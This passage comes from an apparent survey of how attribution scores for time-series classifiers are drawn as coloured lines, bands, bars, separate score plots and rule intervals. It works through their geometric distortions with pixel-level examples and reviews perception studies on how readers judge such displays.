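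Smoothness didn't make the scores less faithful on average. When the researchers deleted the highest-scoring points first, accuracy fell faster with TimeREISE than with the other five methods. But they acknowledge that smoothness may conflict with exact correctness. In one artificial series with a single abnormal peak, every method marked the peak, but TimeREISE and occlusion also marked the points beside it. Mercier and colleagues defend this by arguing that changing the neighbours affects the peak. That is reasonable if the classifier compares the peak with its surroundings. The plot would look the same if the classifier used only the peak's height, in which case the extra marks would be a by-product of the masks.

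Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP*, measured this kind of spreading on data where they knew which points were relevant. They inserted two bursts of waves into otherwise flat series of 200 points and wrote a simple program that classified each series by counting the waves. Their method scores a sliding window of 20 points, then gives each point the average score of the windows that contain it. It marked 97.5% of the relevant points, but only 48.6% of the points it marked were relevant. Many of the irrelevant points it marked lay just outside the bursts.

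To fix this, they keep only the windows that score more than a tenth of the maximum, join the ones that touch, and rescore each joined region. This raised the share of correct marks to 95.2% but lowered the share of relevant points found to 78.0%. On five real datasets, the sharper version was slightly less faithful on average, though it was much more faithful on one and much less faithful on another.

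Smoothing can also hide large opposite scores. If a model subtracts point 4 from point 5 in the example series, its output is 8 − 7 = 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores are −7 and +8, and averaging them gives 0.5 for each point. The average correctly shows that the pair had a small net effect, but not that the model compared the two points.

### Choosing the scale

Many programs give the strongest colour or the greatest width to the largest score in the plot. Suppose a second series has the same curve as the twelve-point series but scores a hundred times smaller, with 0.006 at point 4 and 0.005 at point 6. Dividing each set of scores by its own maximum makes the two plots identical, even though the first set explains a rise in probability from about 60% to about 80% and the second a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point.

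*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for heatmaps of grain photographs. It recommends one scale for a whole set of explanations from the same method, so that a weak explanation looks weak. *CoLaX* instead divides each series by its own maximum. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a concept appears in an image, reports a related error. Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum substantially increased the apparent activation in images that didn't contain the concept.

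On a shared scale, a single extreme score can make everything else pale. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the maximum can also keep growing as the sample gets larger, and considers it suitable for display but not for comparing models. Tětková and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of scores exceed. However, all scores above it look the same. On a single crimping curve of 500 points, the five strongest would be indistinguishable, which matters if the model relies on a narrow spike.

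Small scores on a shared scale don't necessarily mean that the model was unsure. If the base value is 4 in log-odds, a probability of about 98%, the prediction can be confident even if this curve adds almost nothing to it. The reader needs to see the base value and the output as well as the coloured line.

Another common method subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range, so that scores run from 0 to 1. TimeREISE ends with this step. The twelve-point scores run from −0.2 to 0.6, so a score of 0 becomes 0.25. Points that contributed nothing therefore get some colour, while point 9, the strongest evidence against class A, becomes 0 and gets none.

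### Keeping or dropping the sign

*CoLaX* also takes the absolute value of each segment's score before scaling. The fitted segments' scores of 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3 become 0.08, 1 and 0.25. The plot would show the dip as moderately important and in the same colour as the hump, although the two pushed the prediction in opposite directions. This is a long-standing practice from image heatmaps. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a recipe that takes absolute values, sums them across the colour channels, caps the result at the 99th percentile and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

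Absolute values are adequate if the reader only wants to know where the model was sensitive. They also keep positive and negative scores from cancelling out, if the software takes them before adding the scores together. In a segment from point 6 to point 9, the scores are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.2. Adding first gives 0.3, and taking absolute values first gives 0.7. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses a third option, which keeps separate scores for positive and negative contributions. The segment would then have 0.5 in favour and 0.2 against, and a plot could show both.

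The same choice arises when software merges several channels into one value per moment. If three channels score 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1, their mean is zero and the moment looks irrelevant. Taking the largest score gives 0.4, which suggests support, and taking the largest absolute score gives 0.5, which doesn't show the direction. Tětková and colleagues warn that such pooling can change the meaning of an explanation.

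Even when a plot preserves the sign, readers need to know which output the sign refers to. Le Nguyen and Ifrim color the curve red where scores are positive and blue where they are negative. With two classes, a positive score means support for the positive class, regardless of which class the model predicted. Tran and colleagues show how this can confuse a reader. Their traffic example separates days with a baseball game from days without one, and on a day without a game, the quiet middle of the curve has a negative score. They interpret that score as evidence for the correct answer, "no game". A reader who takes blue to mean evidence against the prediction would think it counted against "no game".

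## Drawing scores on, around and beside the curve

After the software has grouped, smoothed and scaled the scores, it needs a rule for drawing them. This rule causes many of a design's faults, and we can find them with simple geometry. In the examples below, neighbouring points of the twelve-point series are 40 pixels apart, and one unit of the signal is 20 pixels high.

### Colour along the line

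The simplest overlay recolours the curve. *TSViz* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for inspecting convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along a signal. The tool calculates the gradient of the output with respect to each input value, takes its absolute value and rescales the results to span 0 to 1. Schlegel and Keim describe the resulting plot as a line that turns red where the score is high. The original figure shows an abnormal sequence of machine readings with and without the importance scores. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the marks fall on the sudden peaks that make the sequence abnormal.

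A coloured line takes up no extra room, and the reader sees the score and the shape of the signal together. But TSViz, like *CoLaX*, does not distinguish support from conflict, so the dip in the twelve-point series would just be a paler red than the hump.

Scores belong to points, but most of the line lies between them, so the software also has to choose a colour for each segment. If each segment takes the average of its two ends, the four segments from point 3 to point 7 get 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.25. The hump is almost evenly red, and the low score at the summit is no longer visible. If each segment takes the score of its left end, the values are 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. The steep rise stays pale and the steep fall turns red, as if the model had used only the fall. A better rule is to split each segment in the middle and give each half the colour of the nearer point.

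Another weakness is that the scores can shrink when the network is very confident, because they depend on the gradient. When a network turns its raw output into a probability ŷ for one of two classes, the gradient contains the factor ŷ(1 − ŷ), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0001 at 0.9999. At exactly 0 or 1 the factor is zero, and Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the scores then vanish. For networks with several classes, they suggest dividing the raw outputs by a number greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the network less certain.

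Rescaling hides this effect as long as any gradient is nonzero, because it sets the largest gradient to 1 however small it was. When they are all zero, the formula divides zero by zero and there is nothing to draw, so the reader gets no explanation for the predictions the network is most certain of.

DFKI, the German research centre that developed *TSViz*, runs a website for the tool that sorts users into three levels of experience. Users at all three levels can see the importance of each input point, including those with no experience of deep learning. The website gives no evidence that these users understand the display.

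### A band around the line

Schlegel and Keim's example of a band overlay is *timeXplain*, the SHAP-based method that scores slices of a series. They describe a pipe around the line whose size and colour both depend on the score, but the original works confirm only the colour. In the main figure by Mujkanovic and colleagues, red slices count towards the correct class and blue slices against it. A similar figure in an earlier thesis, Mujkanovic (2019), *Explaining the Predictions of Any Time Series Classifier*, has a colour scale labelled "Impact" that runs from −0.02 to 0.02. Neither caption mentions the pipe's width, and the *timeXplain* paper gives no rule for it.

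The colours in these figures refer to the series' true class, which may differ from the class the model predicted. In a two-class problem, the blue parts of a misclassified series are therefore the ones that led to the mistake.

The figure by Mujkanovic and colleagues shows explanations of two classifiers for the same series, a recording of an actor drawing a gun. One classifier relies mostly on the draw, and the other on the absence of a dip when the actor lowers an arm. A band can mark where that dip would have been, but the curve inside the band looks normal. The reader has to know what other recordings look like at that moment, which no marking on this curve can show.

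Where a designer does want the width to depend on the score, a simple rule is:

half-width = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × |score| / largest |score|

The half-width is the distance from the curve to either edge of the band. If it ranges from 1 to 10 pixels, point 4 gets 10 pixels, point 5 gets 2.5, point 6 gets 8.5 and point 9 gets 4. Points that scored zero get 1 pixel, so the band has no gaps.

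Because of the minimum width, the band at point 4 is only four times as wide as the band at point 5, although the score is six times as large. Points that contributed nothing also get a band two pixels wide, which a reader could mistake for a small contribution. Setting the minimum to zero makes the widths proportional to the scores (10, 1.7, 8.3 and 3.3 pixels) and leaves only the line where the score is zero.

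The software must also decide in which direction to measure the half-width h. The easy way is vertically, from y − h to y + h. On a flat stretch the band is then 2h thick. On a slope, however, people see the distance straight across the band, which is shorter than the vertical distance between its edges:

visible thickness = 2h × cos θ

Here θ is the angle of the slope on the screen. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the band looks half as thick as it would where the curve is flat. At 85 degrees, a band meant to be 20 pixels thick looks less than 2 pixels thick.

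This matters in the running example because the strongest score lies at the top of a steep rise. Between points 3 and 4, the curve climbs 80 pixels over a horizontal distance of 40, an angle of about 63 degrees. Just before point 4, the 20-pixel band looks about 9 pixels thick. On the flat bottom of the dip, just after point 9, the band is 8 pixels thick, although the score there is only a third as large. Doubling the plot's height steepens the rise to 76 degrees and shrinks its band to about 5 pixels, so the stronger score now has the thinner band even though the data and scores are unchanged.

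Measuring at right angles to the curve keeps the thickness constant. The edges then lie at:

(x − h sin θ, y + h cos θ) and (x + h sin θ, y − h cos θ)

This method distorts sharp peaks. On the inside of a bend, the band's edge folds over itself wherever the half-width h is larger than the bend's radius. If a spike is 10 pixels wide at its base and h is 10 pixels, the band on each side reaches across to the other, and the spike becomes a solid wedge. If the band is semi-transparent and the software paints it piece by piece, the overlap also turns darker, which suggests a stronger score.

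On the outside of a peak, the software must fill the gap between two edges that point in different directions. If it extends both edges until they meet in a point, called a mitre, the tip is h / sin(φ/2) from the real peak, where h is the half-width and φ is the angle between the two sides of the spike. For a 20-degree spike and a half-width of 10 pixels, the tip is 58 pixels too high, or almost three units of signal. A rounded join adds only 10 pixels.

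A band drawn at right angles to the curve also spreads sideways where the curve is steep. If 500 points span 1,000 pixels, a band extending 10 pixels to each side of a nearly vertical stretch covers five points on each side that may have scores of zero. A vertical offset avoids both problems, because the curve has one height at each moment and the band extends straight up and down from it.

The two methods also differ in the area they colour. Over one 40-pixel time step, a vertical band with a constant half-width of 10 pixels covers 800 square pixels on any slope. A right-angled band covers 800 on the flat and about 1,790 on the rise from point 3 to point 4. The previous section's rule was that a band's area can show the sum of a segment's scores while its width shows their mean. That rule therefore holds only for vertical offsets with a minimum of zero. A designer must choose between correct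 areas and correct thickness. I expect thickness to matter more for a signal with steep flanks, because a vertical band nearly vanishes at a sudden jump and can hide the feature that the model used.

### Bars on the line

Bars attached to the curve show the score by their length. MTSeer, a tool by Xu and colleagues for comparing forecasting models, draws them above and below the line of the forecast quantity, according to Schlegel and Keim. Each bar shows how much one input feature contributed to the predicted value, measured by SHAP, whereas colouring on a heartbeat given to a classifier shows which moments influenced the label.

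Suppose a model forecasts a value of 20 from a base value of 14. One feature contributes +5, another +3 and a third −2. The positive bars stack to a height of 8 above the line, and the negative bar extends 2 below it. The reader can see that the features push the forecast in opposite directions, but has to subtract 2 from 8 to get the net change of 6.

MTSeer can also show two models on the same data, with arrows and coloured lines showing the direction and size of their differences. In the example that Schlegel and Keim reproduce, a simple feed-forward network has more widely spread contributions than an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

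Schlegel and Keim think the design does not suit univariate series, because "the additive property is not given". That seems too strong, since SHAP scores for the points of a single series do add up, as in the twelve-point example. A single series has only one score per moment, so there is nothing to stack, but one bar per point still works.

The more serious problem is that the bars stand on the curve, so they start at different heights. If a score of 1 equals 50 pixels, the bars at points 4, 5 and 6 are 30, 5 and 25 pixels long. The curve is 140, 160 and 140 pixels high there, so the tops of the bars are at 170, 165 and 165 pixels. A reader who follows the tops sees a nearly level row, although the score at point 4 is six times the score at point 5. Moving the bars to a straight baseline below the plot solves this, but separates them from the curve.

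Bars also need horizontal space. They are easy to tell apart at 40 pixels per point, but at 2 pixels per point they merge into a filled shape whose upper edge is the signal plus the score. That edge looks like a second signal, but it doesn't correspond to any measured quantity.

### A second plot under the signal

A separate line plot of the scores has its own vertical axis, so the reader can compare scores on a common scale and see whether each is positive or negative. It is not an overlay, because the signal carries no marks. Schlegel and Keim credit the design to TSInsight and say that it lets experts look more closely at both curves, but they object that finding the matching moment in the other plot is not trivial. A shared time axis and a vertical guide line through both plots make this easier.

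The second curve in TSInsight is actually not a plot of scores in the usual sense. Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues (2021), in *TSInsight*, put an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, between the signal and the classifier. They then train the autoencoder to keep the total of these terms small:

classification error + γ × (squared difference between input and output) + β × (sum of the output's absolute values)

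Another term keeps the autoencoder's weights small. The β term pushes every output value towards zero, while the classification error counteracts it where the classification depends on that value. The γ term keeps the remaining values aligned with the original signal. The result is a sparse copy of the signal, with values close to zero wherever they are not needed for the classification.

This copy is easy to misread as a score curve. If the autoencoder kept points 4 and 6 of the example perfectly and suppressed everything else, the second plot would show 7 at both points, because the signal is 7 there. Siddiqui and colleagues use the size of the output as the importance of each point, but a large output may only reflect a large measurement. Likewise, a negative output reflects a negative measurement and does not indicate evidence against the class. If the classifier relies on a value that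 happens to be zero, the copy is zero there whether the autoencoder kept the value or suppressed it.

The weights β and γ are also hard to set, and the researchers found manual tuning better than an automatic rule. A larger β gives a more readable copy but can make the classifier less accurate. *TSInsight* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that adding the autoencoder raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% on a set of engine recordings and lowered it from 86.0% to 84.1% on a set of foetal heartbeats. The classifier thus behaves somewhat differently on the sparse copy than on the original signal, which makes the copy an imperfect guide to the original predictions.

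A separate plot can show scores that an overlay can't, because they have no position on the curve. Besides time slices, *timeXplain* can score frequency bands and the mean and standard deviation of the whole series. Frequency scores need a plot of the spectrum, and the other two need only a pair of bars. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) reviews six frameworks that explicitly support time series and finds only one method that gives explanations in terms of frequency.

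Drawing frequency-based evidence on the curve can mislead. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example of a model that responds to certain frequencies. Removing a spike from the signal weakens those frequencies and changes the output, so the slice with the spike gets a high score. A band around the spike would suggest that the model detects spikes.

### Intervals taken from rules

None of the designs so far shows how far a marked value could move before it stopped supporting the prediction. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) try to show this in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* by converting SHAP or LIME scores into rules. Their method uses the scores to pick the most important moments and channels, then looks for a range of values at each chosen moment that keeps the predicted class the same. The result is an IF-THEN rule with a confidence (how reliably the rule leads to the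 class) and a coverage (how much of the data it applies to).

For the twelve-point series, such a rule might assign class A if the value at point 4 is above 6 and at most 8, and the value at point 6 is above 5.5 and at most 8. PHAR draws the rule on the signal as vertical markers. One marker would run from 6 to 8 at point 4 and another from 5.5 to 8 at point 6, with the curve passing through both.

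The markers show that the height of the shoulders matters and roughly how much it can vary, whereas a coloured line shows only that something about points 4 and 6 was important. But the markers don't show that point 4 scored slightly higher than point 6, and the dip disappears from the plot unless the rule includes it. A reader used to bars could also mistake a long marker, which means a wide range of permitted values, for a high score.

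Such rules also depend on exact timing. If the same hump occurs one step later, the value at point 4 is 3 and the rule no longer applies, even if the classifier recognises the hump at any position.

Different attribution methods often lead to different rules for the same series. PHAR has several ways to merge them into one rule, such as taking their union or weighting them by quality. This gives the reader a single set of markers but hides the disagreement between methods, which may be worth knowing about.

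Mozolewski and colleagues argue that the markers help experts check the model's logic and find errors faster, because the plot shows how the rule lines up with the signal. They measure quality by confidence, coverage, the number of conditions in a rule and the share of series that get an explanation. None of these measures involves a reader, so they do not test whether the markers make experts faster.

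### The case for bands over heatmaps

Schlegel and Keim argue that the band's large, strongly coloured parts draw attention to the most relevant stretches, and that a small pipe still lets readers find the less important ones. They tested neither claim with readers. Mujkanovic and colleagues cite an earlier study by Guillemé and colleagues as a sign that people can understand explanations of this kind, but their own experiments compare classifiers and involve no readers.

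Both claims depend on the geometry. Width can draw attention to strong scores only if the visible thickness follows the score, which it doesn't on steep stretches when the offset is vertical. Weak parts stay visible only if the largest score is not too large. In the example, point 10 has a score of −0.1 and a half-width of 2.5 pixels, compared with 1 pixel for a score of zero. If another point on the same scale scored 6.0, the half-width at point 10 would fall to 1.15 pixels, too close to 1 pixel for a reader to see the difference.

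Another argument for overlays is that they show the score and the shape of the signal in one place. This is also untested in these works. The argument is convincing when overlays are compared with a standalone heatmap or a separate plot of scores, which make the reader match two pictures. It is weaker when they are compared with background shading, which already puts the colour directly behind the relevant part of the curve.

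Unlike heatmaps, bands can also be mistaken for a display of uncertainty. Many scientific plots draw a strip around a line that widens where the value is less certain, so a reader could take the wide band at point 4 to mean that the measurement was unreliable. A clear legend should help, though none of these works tests whether it does.

*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* found that the same attribution method can give substantially different explanations in different frameworks. A band and a heatmap made in different frameworks may therefore show different scores, and readers might prefer one picture because of its scores rather than the way it displays them.

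### Negative scores and colour-blind readers

The width of a symmetrical band shows only the absolute score, so colour usually shows the sign, with red for support and blue for conflict. If a printer turns both colours into the same grey, points 4 and 9 differ only in width, and the dip looks like weaker evidence for the same class.

A one-sided band, like bars, can show a score's sign without colour. It extends above the curve where the score is positive and below it where the score is negative, so point 4 gets 10 pixels above and point 9 gets 4 pixels below. On steep stretches, though, a band drawn at right angles to the curve lies mostly beside it. The positive side is on the left of a steep rise and on the right of a steep fall, which makes the sign hard to read. Offsetting the band vertically keeps "above" and "below" clear but makes the band thin again on steep stretches.

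Colour matters most for readers who confuse red with green, the most common form of colour blindness. They can usually tell red from blue. The scale that van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used for their coloured circles, which runs from blue through green to red, is riskier because the green and red can look alike. A scale from white to red is safer because it also varies in lightness, but its light end disappears on a white page. Starting from mid-grey keeps the line visible, provided the red is clearly darker or lighter than the grey.

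A band that varies in both width and colour loses less information for colour-blind readers than a coloured line of constant thickness, because they can also judge the size of a score by the band's width. Schlegel and Keim do not discuss colour blindness, so this argument rests on the design and has not been tested with readers.

### Long or noisy signals and many channels

All overlays need some space between neighbouring points. With 5,000 points on a plot 1,000 pixels wide, five points share each column of pixels, so the software must combine their scores or let the last one drawn cover the others. Zooming in separates the points, and Schlegel and Keim propose a workflow where the user starts with an overview and opens the detailed scores only where needed.

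Noise causes trouble even on shorter series. Suppose a signal alternately rises and falls 20 pixels for every 2 pixels across. Its slopes are about 84 degrees, so a vertical band with a half-width of 10 pixels looks only 2 pixels thick, and its edges are as jagged as the signal. A band measured at right angles to the curve, with rounded joins, becomes a solid strip 40 pixels high. With a half-width of 2.5 pixels, the strip is still 25 pixels high, because most of its height comes from the noise. The wider band should look four times as thick as the narrower one, but it looks only 1.6 times as thick.

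One solution is to draw the band around a smoothed copy of the signal and put the original line on top. The band's thickness then reflects the scores again. But the noisy line will stick out of a narrow band on both sides, and the reader needs to know that the band follows the trend, not the individual jumps.

With several channels, each signal usually needs its own panel. Siddiqui and colleagues used a dataset with ten channels. On a screen area 600 pixels high, each panel would get 60 pixels, and a band 20 pixels thick would take up a third of the panel.

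A shared scale also matters across channels. Siddiqui and colleagues used artificial machine data for both TSViz and TSInsight, and they put no anomalies in the pressure signal to see how the network would treat it. If software scaled each channel by its own largest score, the pressure line would have a full-strength mark somewhere even if all its scores were tiny.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *SigTime*, whose display marks learned patterns rather than attribution scores on the signal. Their learning method can handle several channels and classes, but they designed the display for one channel and two classes. For multivariate data in general, they mention small separate plots, lines on shared axes, and braided graphs, which draw the signals as overlapping filled areas with the smallest value at each moment in front.

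The table compares the designs. The lengths and channel counts come from the data used in the works named, and the limits follow from the geometry described above.

| Design | Visual encoding | Sign | Length of series | Number of channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured line (TSViz) | Colour along the curve | Lost in TSViz; a two-sided colour scale would keep it | 50 steps in TSViz; longer series work until points share pixels | 2 or 3 in TSViz; one panel each |
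| Band (timeXplain) | Colour, and width according to Schlegel and Keim | Colour, or the side of the curve if the band is one-sided | About 150 steps in the gun example; steep or noisy signals distort the width | One panel each; bands take extra height |
| Bars (MTSeer) | Length, measured from the curve | Above or below the curve | Short series, with visible gaps between points | Several features on one forecast line |
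| Separate plot of scores | Position on its own axis | Above or below zero | As long as the signal plot allows | Two panels for each channel |
| Sparse copy of the signal (TSInsight) | Height of the values that remain | Not shown; a minus sign belongs to the signal | 50 to 946 steps | 1 to 10 |
| Marked intervals (PHAR) | Position and extent of vertical markers | Not shown; the markers give conditions for the predicted class | Long series, if the rule has few conditions | One panel each; a rule can combine channels |

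## How readers judge colour, width, length and position

Geometry determines a mark's width and colour strength on the screen, but not how people judge them. Researchers have measured such judgements on bar charts, scatterplots, text, photographs and small line charts. None of the experiments in this section showed people attribution scores on a time series, so any conclusions about overlays drawn from them are predictions.

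### The accuracy ranking

*Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) ranks visual encodings by how accurately people read numbers from them. Position on a common scale comes first, then position on separate but identical scales, then length and angle, then area, then volume, and finally shading and colour saturation.

By this ranking, a separate plot of the scores should be the most accurate display, because the reader judges position on one axis. Bars standing on the curve start at different heights, so the reader has to compare their lengths. The width of a band is also a length. Cleveland and McGill argue that people read the vertical gap between two curves as a length, and the edges of a band are two such curves. A coloured line relies on colour, which ranks last.

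The experiments covered only part of the ranking. In the main one, 51 people looked at bar charts with two marked parts and estimated what percentage the smaller part was of the larger. Their average errors were 40% to 250% larger when they compared lengths than when they compared positions. In a second experiment, errors were about twice as large for angles in pie charts as for positions in bar charts. Neither experiment included colour, so its last place was a hypothesis. *An experiment in graphical perception* later tested six judgements and found that position was the most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. Accuracy also depended on the distance between the two objects being compared, which could matter for marks at opposite ends of a long signal.

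Area has its own problem. Cleveland and McGill cite a law from psychophysics:

perceived size = k × (actual size)^α

The exponent α is close to 1 for length but usually smaller for area. If α is 0.8 for area and a reader judges a band by its area, a segment that contributed 1.5 times as much as another will look only about 1.4 times as large. The exponent also varies from person to person, so a designer can't correct for it exactly.

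Putting each bar in a frame of the same height can make bars easier to compare. Two bars of 27 and 28 pixels differ by about 4%, which is hard to see. In frames 30 pixels high, the empty parts are 3 and 2 pixels, so one is 50% longer than the other. This would help only with strong scores, because a short bar leaves a long empty part. A dense signal also wouldn't leave enough room for the frames.

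Later reviewers are cautious about applying the ranking everywhere. Zeng and Battle (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, reviewed 59 papers on chart perception and describe continual changes and contradictions in the advice. Lee, Park and colleagues write that the ranking has critical limitations in modern design. Quadri and Rosen (2021), in *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, stress that the best encoding depends on the task. Cleveland and McGill asked people to estimate ratios, but someone looking at an overlay usually wants to find the strongest stretch and seldom needs to know the ratio between two scores.

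### Colour on a thin line

A colour scale works only if readers can tell its colours apart. Designers often measure the difference between two colours in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness (L), one from green to red (a) and one from blue to yellow (b):

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

A colour difference of one unit is roughly the smallest a person can see, but this applies to large, isolated patches, about 50 or 250 pixels wide, viewed in ideal conditions.

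Szafir (2017), in *Modeling Color Difference for Visualization Design*, tested how well people tell colours apart on the small marks found in real charts. Crowdworkers compared two coloured points, bars or lines among grey ones. In the experiment with lines, 79 people judged whether two lines between 2 and 9 pixels thick had the same colour. The smaller the mark, the greater the colour difference had to be for people to notice it. Colours were easier to tell apart on bars and lines than on points of the same thickness.

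Suppose an overlay's colour scale runs from grey to red over 60 CIELAB units, for scores from 0 to 0.6. Points 4 and 6 of the twelve-point series score 0.6 and 0.5, so their colours are 10 units apart. If readers needed a difference of 12 units to tell colours apart on a 2-pixel line but only 6 on a 10-pixel band (both thresholds are invented), they could distinguish the two scores on the band but not on the line.

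This is a good argument for bands over coloured lines, and a better one for background shading, which gives each colour even more room. Lines may also lose their advantage over points when a high score lasts for only one point. If neighbouring points are 2 pixels apart, that score colours only a dot on a flat line 2 pixels thick. However, Szafir's participants compared separate marks, whereas neighbouring colours in an overlay touch, which may make an abrupt change easier to see.

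Readers may find it hard to tell the sign of weak scores in a band that varies in both width and colour. Smart and Szafir found in *Measuring the Separability of Shape, Size, and Color in Scatterplots* that people's judgements of size and colour affect each other. Weak scores in such a band are both narrow and pale, and only the colour shows their sign.

### Word length and perceived importance

Text is a useful parallel to a segmented signal because words appear in a row and differ in length. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word on a red background of varying strength. After each sentence, participants rated how important one of its words had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the shades at random, so any other influence on the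 ratings had to come from the readers or the display.

The shade had by far the strongest effect on the 7,442 ratings analysed, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise came from the coloured box, which was wider behind longer words. Words with strong positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings, probably because participants mixed in their own opinion of what should matter. Several comments showed that people treated a very light shade as no colour.

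Participants also rated the same shade lower when more of the other words in the sentence were darker. A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effect of word length but not the effect of the other words' shades. In that study, the influence of length levelled off after about 15 characters.

In a third study, 60 people rated words whose scores came from Integrated Gradients. Each person saw 50 sentences with coloured backgrounds, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars. The correction used the first study's results to make a word paler if people were likely to overrate it and darker if they were likely to underrate it. It removed the drift in ratings during the session but replaced one distortion by word length with another. The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length. They stood in a separate area and shared a scale from 0 to 1,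 so a long word got no extra ink.

Schuff and colleagues' study shows that bars can remove one irrelevant influence on people's ratings. The researchers also expected bars to stop people from judging scores relative to the rest of the sentence, but they didn't. Because the study had no correct rating for each word, we can't tell from it which display people read most accurately overall.

### Doctors who disliked bars

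*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for bars. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study design, with the help of a language model's prediction. The display showed the model's attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each word. Researchers dispute whether these weights explain predictions. The abstract appeared as plain text, with coloured backgrounds, with darker print for more important words, or with a horizontal bar under each word.

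The experts rated how helpful the highlighting was on a scale of 1 to 5. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. For randomised trials, dark print averaged 2.34 and bars 1.62. The model's stated probability was rated higher, averaging above 4 for every type of article.

The experts also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about workload. Lower is better except in the last column:

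| Display | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker print | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars under words | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

These averages are rough because they come from only five people and have standard deviations between about 16 and 31 points. One expert with a strong dislike of bars could account for much of the difference. Oddly, the experts thought they performed better with bars than with coloured backgrounds, although they found bars more frustrating.

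Carvallo and colleagues go a bit too far in concluding that their result contradicts the principle that designers should choose the most precise encoding. The accuracy ranking predicts errors in reading values, whereas the experts rated helpfulness, and the paper does not compare how many articles the experts sorted correctly with each display. The bars also differed from those in the study by Schuff and colleagues. Each began under its own word, so readers had to compare lengths without a common starting line.

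Still, the conflict matters for overlays. A bar under each word of an abstract gives a doctor a second thing to look at while reading. Someone reading a heartbeat trace likewise has to follow the curve. People may make smaller errors with a display when they use it carefully, but still ignore it or switch it off.

### Marks that cover too much

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how people judge whether an explanation fits an object in a photograph. They drew Grad-CAM scores as a heatmap, as contour lines, or as a mask that showed only the regions above a threshold. Each of the 90 participants saw one kind of display. In each of 60 trials, participants looked at nine versions with different settings and selected those that captured the object well.

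When the scores fitted the object poorly, the kind of display made little difference. As the fit improved, people accepted more versions, especially with heatmaps and contours. The researchers measured fit as the area shared by the object and the high scores, divided by the total area they covered. An increase of 0.1 in fit went with about 0.8 more accepted versions for heatmaps, 0.85 for contours and 0.44 for masks. People seem to have used the gradations to discount weakly marked regions. Five contour levels worked about as well as a continuous heatmap, though they took slightly more mental effort.

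People also accepted more versions when the scores spilled over the edge of the object (3.6 of nine on average) than when they covered too little of it (2.4). This is worrying for smoothed scores, because readers may find them more convincing when the marks spread to points the model did not use. But the participants judged whether the marks fitted an object, not whether they reflected the model's reasoning, and many signals have no object with a clear outline. The experiment didn't test width, length or position.

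### Size and colour in small line charts

*The Now and Then* (Purdue, Bertini and Tory, 2026) comes closest to overlays because it changed marks on line plots. The charts showed the output of factory machines and involved no model or explanation. Participants saw a grid of 16 small charts, each with 15 points, and answered questions about the latest value or the trend.

In the first experiment, which analysed data from 49 people, one design drew a marker on the last point of each curve and made it larger for higher values. This cut the time to find the machine with the highest current output by 28%, from about 10 seconds to about 7. The researchers had expected position to work better than size, in line with the accuracy ranking, but size worked better for this task. Part of the benefit may have come from the label inside the marker, since its text grew too.

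When people had to find three machines with rising output, a sized marker in the corner of the chart made them 19% slower, but a sized marker on the curve did not slow them significantly. This modestly supports placing marks on the signal. None of the designs made a significant difference when people looked up a single machine, so the benefit may be limited to searching across many charts.

The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, compared two ways of showing that a value was outside an acceptable range. One coloured the points outside the range, and the other drew a horizontal grey strip across the plot to show the range. Purdue and colleagues call this strip a band, but it is not a band overlay. People found machines that were currently outside the range 11% faster with coloured points than with the strip. With a larger marker as well, they were 32% to 34% faster. They also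 made fewer errors when judging past values. With the strip, they tended to choose the machine with the longest unbroken stretch outside the range and overlook one that had spent more time outside it in separate stretches.

In these two experiments, people mostly preferred the designs they performed best with. They rated the sized markers among the easiest designs in the first experiment and preferred coloured points to strips in the second. The conflict between preference and performance in the medical study is therefore not a general rule. When the task is to find something quickly, the more noticeable display can be both more effective and more popular.

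Purdue and colleagues describe an experiment by Fuchs and colleagues with very small time series charts. Participants detected peaks and trends most accurately with line layouts, and position or length worked better than colour for comparing values. This is a reason to draw the signal as a line, as overlays and background shading both do, rather than as a row of coloured cells.

### Predictions for overlays

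The text study suggests that longer segments will look more important than their scores warrant. To test this, researchers could give segments of 5, 20 and 80 points the same total score, draw them in the same colour and ask readers how much each one contributed. If segment length affects readers as word length does, their ratings will rise with duration, at least up to a point. Those higher ratings would be wrong because the colour shows each segment's total score, not its average per point. The effect should be strong for shading and weak for a single bar per segment on a common baseline. On a coloured line, steep segments should also look more important because they contain more ink.

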